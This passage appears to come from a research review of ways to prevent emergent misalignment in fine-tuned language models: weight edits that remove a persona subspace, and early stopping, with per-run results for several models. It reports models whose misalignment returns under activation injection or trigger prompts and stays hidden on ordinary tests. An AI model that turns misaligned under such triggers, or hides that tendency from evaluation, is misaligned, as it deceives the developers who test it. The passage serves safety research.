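The third edit failed most clearly. Nadaf projected the carrier, his name for the persona subspace at each of the three layers, out of the weights that write to the residual stream. To test whether the edit had removed the disposition or only suppressed it, he injected the persona direction into the activations at increasing doses and recorded the dose at which the margin passed a set threshold. If the edit had removed the disposition, the model should need a larger dose and respond less steeply to further increases.

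The edited model passed the threshold at a dose of 0.15, the same as the unedited model. Its response was 1.21 times as steep, so it was slightly more sensitive. Injecting a random direction never brought the behaviour back. When Nadaf extracted the carrier again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace he had cleared. No training took place between the edit and this measurement, so the network must have rebuilt the carrier from what the edit left, perhaps because components the edit missed still wrote along those directions.

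The injection test is demanding because it puts the persona directly into the activations, bypassing the weights that the edit changed. The later layers that respond to the persona were intact, so one would expect the dose to be unchanged even if the edited weights could no longer produce the persona. The pretrained model also fails the test, since injecting the same subspace makes it misaligned too. An edit that only undid the reliance added by fine-tuning would return the model to that state, which may be all that the developer wants.

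A low misalignment rate on ordinary prompts doesn't show that an edit worked. When Nadaf added a trigger prompt like those used in inoculation, the edited model's margin passed the threshold, though he tested only one setting. Dubiński and colleagues had found a similar pattern in models that seemed safe on standard questions.

These failures don't rule out all editing after training. The three edits turned activation directions into weight directions by the same method, and the result overlapped with the misalignment direction in the weights about as much as expected by chance. Nadaf has not tried editing out the weight directions that misaligned models share. One could test the closest alternative with existing methods, by subtracting GRASP's strongest pair from each matrix of the naive model and then running the same injection and trigger tests.

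### Stopping before the misbehaviour appears

With early stopping, the developer doesn't have to decide what to remove. They save checkpoints during ordinary fine-tuning, test each one, and keep the latest that still behaves well. Schreiber and Goldstein tried this on the seven runs, each about 40 steps long, in which insecure code had caused misalignment. They called a checkpoint safe if its alignment scores were not significantly worse than those of the same model trained on secure code. They measured task learning as the share of the run's total increase in insecure coding that had occurred by that checkpoint.

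On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by the last safe checkpoint, though two of the seven had learned less than 90%. The table also shows the same analysis for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Seed numbers distinguish runs of the same model.

| Run | Last safe step, alignment | Task learned | Last safe step, truthfulness | Task learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
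| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 8 | 93.3% | 12 | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 8 | 100.0% | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 36 | 98.5% | 3 | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 24 | 96.6% | no decline | – |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 12 | 75.1% | 36 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 32 | 100.0% | no decline | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 28 | 87.2% | 32 | 93.2% |

The safe step ranges from 8 to 36, and it differs between two runs of the same Qwen model, so a developer can't pick a stopping point in advance. The safe step also depends on the test. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base stayed aligned until it had learned nearly the whole task, but it became less truthful almost immediately. A developer who required both tests to pass would keep 90% of the task in four of the seven runs, assuming all earlier checkpoints also pass.

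"Safe" here means only that the test found no significant difference. One DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run counted as unaffected on this basis, although the finished model's alignment score was 1.34 points lower with insecure code than with secure code, on a scale from 0 to 10. One Qwen3-235B run counted as misaligned with a smaller difference of 1.02 points. Searching backwards for the first checkpoint that passes also favours checkpoints that pass by luck, so a developer should retest the chosen checkpoint with new prompts.

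The misbehaviour may also begin before the test detects it. In Nadaf's insecure-code runs, 95% of the margin's total change had occurred by step 20 of 375. Most of that change also occurred with the educational version of the data, so it wasn't specific to malice. The gap between the two versions was 2.9 at step 20 and 4.5 at the end, which suggests that more than half of the effect specific to malice was present by step 20.

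Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that hostile prompts can bring back some misalignment in early-stopped models, at rates similar to those of models trained on secure code. Elsewhere in the paper, they limit this finding to DeepSeek-V3.1 and report that the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained version. Early stopping may therefore have hidden the Qwen model's tendency toward misalignment without preventing it.

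Early stopping failed when the task was close to the misbehaviour. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average 38.6% of the way through training, and early stopping could not prevent this in any of them while keeping 90% of task performance. Part of this result comes from how alignment was measured, because the test includes questions about harm and human safety that overlap with the medical task. But a developer with such a dataset would need a method that separates the task from the misbehaviour during training.

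For a task like insecure code, early stopping is a sensible first choice if the developer has a test that would catch the misbehaviour. It doesn't require concept directions or access to activations, but the published criterion requires a second fine-tune on clean data for comparison. Early stopping doesn't protect against someone later resuming training on the same data, and it can't help with a side effect that nobody has thought to test for.

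A developer can combine early stopping with a block. BLOCK-EM worked for one epoch but failed over longer training, so it needs a stopping rule anyway. To measure how much BLOCK-EM's penalty adds to early stopping, one could save checkpoints within the first epoch, with and without the penalty, and compare misalignment at equal task performance.
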